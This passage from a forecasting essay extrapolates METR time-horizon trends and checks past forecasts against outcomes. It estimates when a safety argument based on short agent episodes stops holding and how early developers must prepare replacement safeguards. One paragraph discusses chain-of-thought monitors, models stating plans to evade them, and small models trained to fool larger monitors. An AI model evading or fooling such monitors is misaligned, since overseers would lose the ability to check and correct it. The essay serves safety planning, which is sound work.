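| *AI 2027* curve for the end of 2025, at 80% success | 4 hours | 0.7 hours | 2.5 too high |
| METR's ceiling for OpenAI models, November 2025 to May 2026 | under 20 hours | 11 hours in June | held |
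| Cotra in January, for the end of 2026 | 24 hours | 40 hours in November | at least 0.7 too low |
| Cotra in March, for the end of 2026 | over 100 hours | 40 hours in November | up to 1.3 too high |

Malo and colleagues ran a more systematic test. They fitted a line to only the frontier models released in 2023 and 2024, then compared it with the eight frontier models that followed. All eight were above the line, typically by a factor of 3.6, which is 1.8 doublings or between six and eight months of progress. Changes in METR's tasks may explain part of the gap.

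The method recommended earlier for choosing a doubling time can take the same kind of test. Suppose a forecaster in late January 2026 started from Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 5.3 hours and came out in late November 2025. METR had just published three doubling times, for windows of different lengths. Ten months later, when Astra came out, they would have predicted:

| Window | Doubling time | Predicted horizon | Error against 40 hours |
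|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 16 hours | 1.4 doublings too low |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 27 hours | 0.6 doublings too low |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 57 hours | 0.5 doublings too high |

The shortest window with about ten frontier agents is the one since 2023, so the rule would have made the forecast about two months late. That is closer than most of the published forecasts, though the rule had the advantage of hindsight. All three predictions also fall within the 13-to-120-hour range around the November reading, so the test can't show that the rule is right.

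Predictions of a slowdown have not come true so far. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post from early 2026, put growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets. The prediction has another year to run, but METR's November figure was a doubling every 3.6 months, which is the same tenfold yearly rate.

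The two forecasts that were clearly too high were made in 2025 and assumed a sharp acceleration. The ones that were too low extended an older, slower trend. Apart from METR's ceiling, these forecasts typically missed by one to two doublings over about a year or less. Agents are only two doublings short of the 167-hour threshold. June 2027 is a reasonable central date for clean tasks at 50% success, but given past errors of this size, agents could have reached the threshold already or could reach it in early 2028.

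### Allowing time to replace the argument

A developer that relies on the short-episode argument needs other safeguards in place before the argument fails. If they are ready too soon, it has paid for some months of protection it didn't yet need. If they are late, agents run for some months with nothing to show that they are safe. Suppose each month of being early costs *a* and each month of being late costs *b*. The expected cost is lowest when the safeguards are ready on the date by which the argument has failed with probability

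$$\frac{a}{a+b}$$

If being a month late is nine times as bad as being a month early, the developer should plan for the date by which one simulation run in ten has failed, and the median date matters very little. For a catastrophe, the ratio is surely higher than nine, so the planning date should be even earlier.

The work also has to start early enough to finish by then. If it takes *L* months, it should begin when the frontier horizon reaches

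$$h_{\text{start}} = \frac{T}{2^{L/D}}$$

| Time needed | *T* = 167 hours, *D* = 3.6 | *T* = 167 hours, *D* = 2.1 | *T* = 2,000 hours, *D* = 3.6 | *T* = 2,000 hours, *D* = 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 94 hours | 62 hours | 1,120 hours | 740 hours |
| 6 months | 53 hours | 23 hours | 630 hours | 280 hours |
| 12 months | 17 hours | 3 hours | 200 hours | 38 hours |

With the horizon at 40 hours, a developer that needs a year to prepare for a 167-hour threshold should already have started. At the fast end of METR's interval, it should start now even if the threshold is a full work year.

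A year is a realistic figure for some safeguards. Monitoring is the obvious replacement for short task horizons, since longer tasks give a monitor more to read. METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) describes early tests in which monitors that could read a model's reasoning were highly effective, largely because the model nearly always stated its plan for evading them. But a small model trained directly against a much larger monitor could learn to fool it. Models with longer horizons were better at both monitoring and evading monitors. A developer would therefore have to test its monitor against agents as capable as those it expects when short horizons no longer ensure safety, and those agents don't exist yet.

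Measuring horizons takes a long time too. METR was already building longer tasks in autumn 2025, because models could do many of the old ones. TH2 arrived a year later, after the frontier horizon had doubled about three times. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take over 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. For 167-hour tasks, the same plan would take 16,700 hours. Timing someone on a 2,000-hour task takes a year, and at the fast end of METR's interval, agents' horizons would reach 2,000 hours before the person finished. Anyone who wants measured human times near a distant threshold therefore has to start collecting them well before they seem necessary.

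### Results that should prompt a new estimate

A forecast with errors this large needs regular revision, and it helps to decide in advance which results would justify one. Small corrections don't. METR's statistical fix in March lowered recent horizons by up to 20%, which moves the date by little more than a month. These would:

- A new reading on TH2 that is more than a factor of two from the trend. At a 3.6-month doubling time, the best agents should be at about 70 hours in February 2027 and 130 in May. One reading in February will say little about the pace, because even the fast and slow ends of the range, 2.1 and 7 months, give 108 and 54 hours. By May they give 290 and 72, which is a large enough gap to see.
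- A new task suite or a change in how METR scores cheating. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives new estimates for 14 of the 33 models on the old suite. Most were inside the old intervals, but the one for GPT-5 still rose by more than half, which is worth over two months. Fithian recommends publishing diagnostic plots with the horizons whenever a suite gains longer tasks. If those plots show difficulty rising more slowly above 40 hours than below, the future doubling time should be shorter.
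- New success rates on delegated work. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October 2026. If the mix of tasks stays the same and β is 1, a doubling time between 3.6 and 4.6 months would bring this to about 70% by April 2027. A figure of 60% or less would support Naam's view that real work is improving more slowly than the benchmarks.
- Evidence from inside a developer that research has sped up or slowed down. METR published its assessment of Anthropic on November 5. Five days later, Lifland and colleagues all expected fully automated AI research in 2027, when the most bullish of them had previously given it an even chance of arriving before 2029.
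- A new way to divide up the hardest step, or a shortcut through it. Halving the threshold brings the date forward by one doubling time, even if agents haven't improved at all.
- For agents under a time cap, a large increase in speed.
- An incident in which agents working alone carry out most of a project that the argument says they can't. At that point the threshold was wrong, and the developer should stop relying on the argument while it investigates, without waiting for another horizon measurement.
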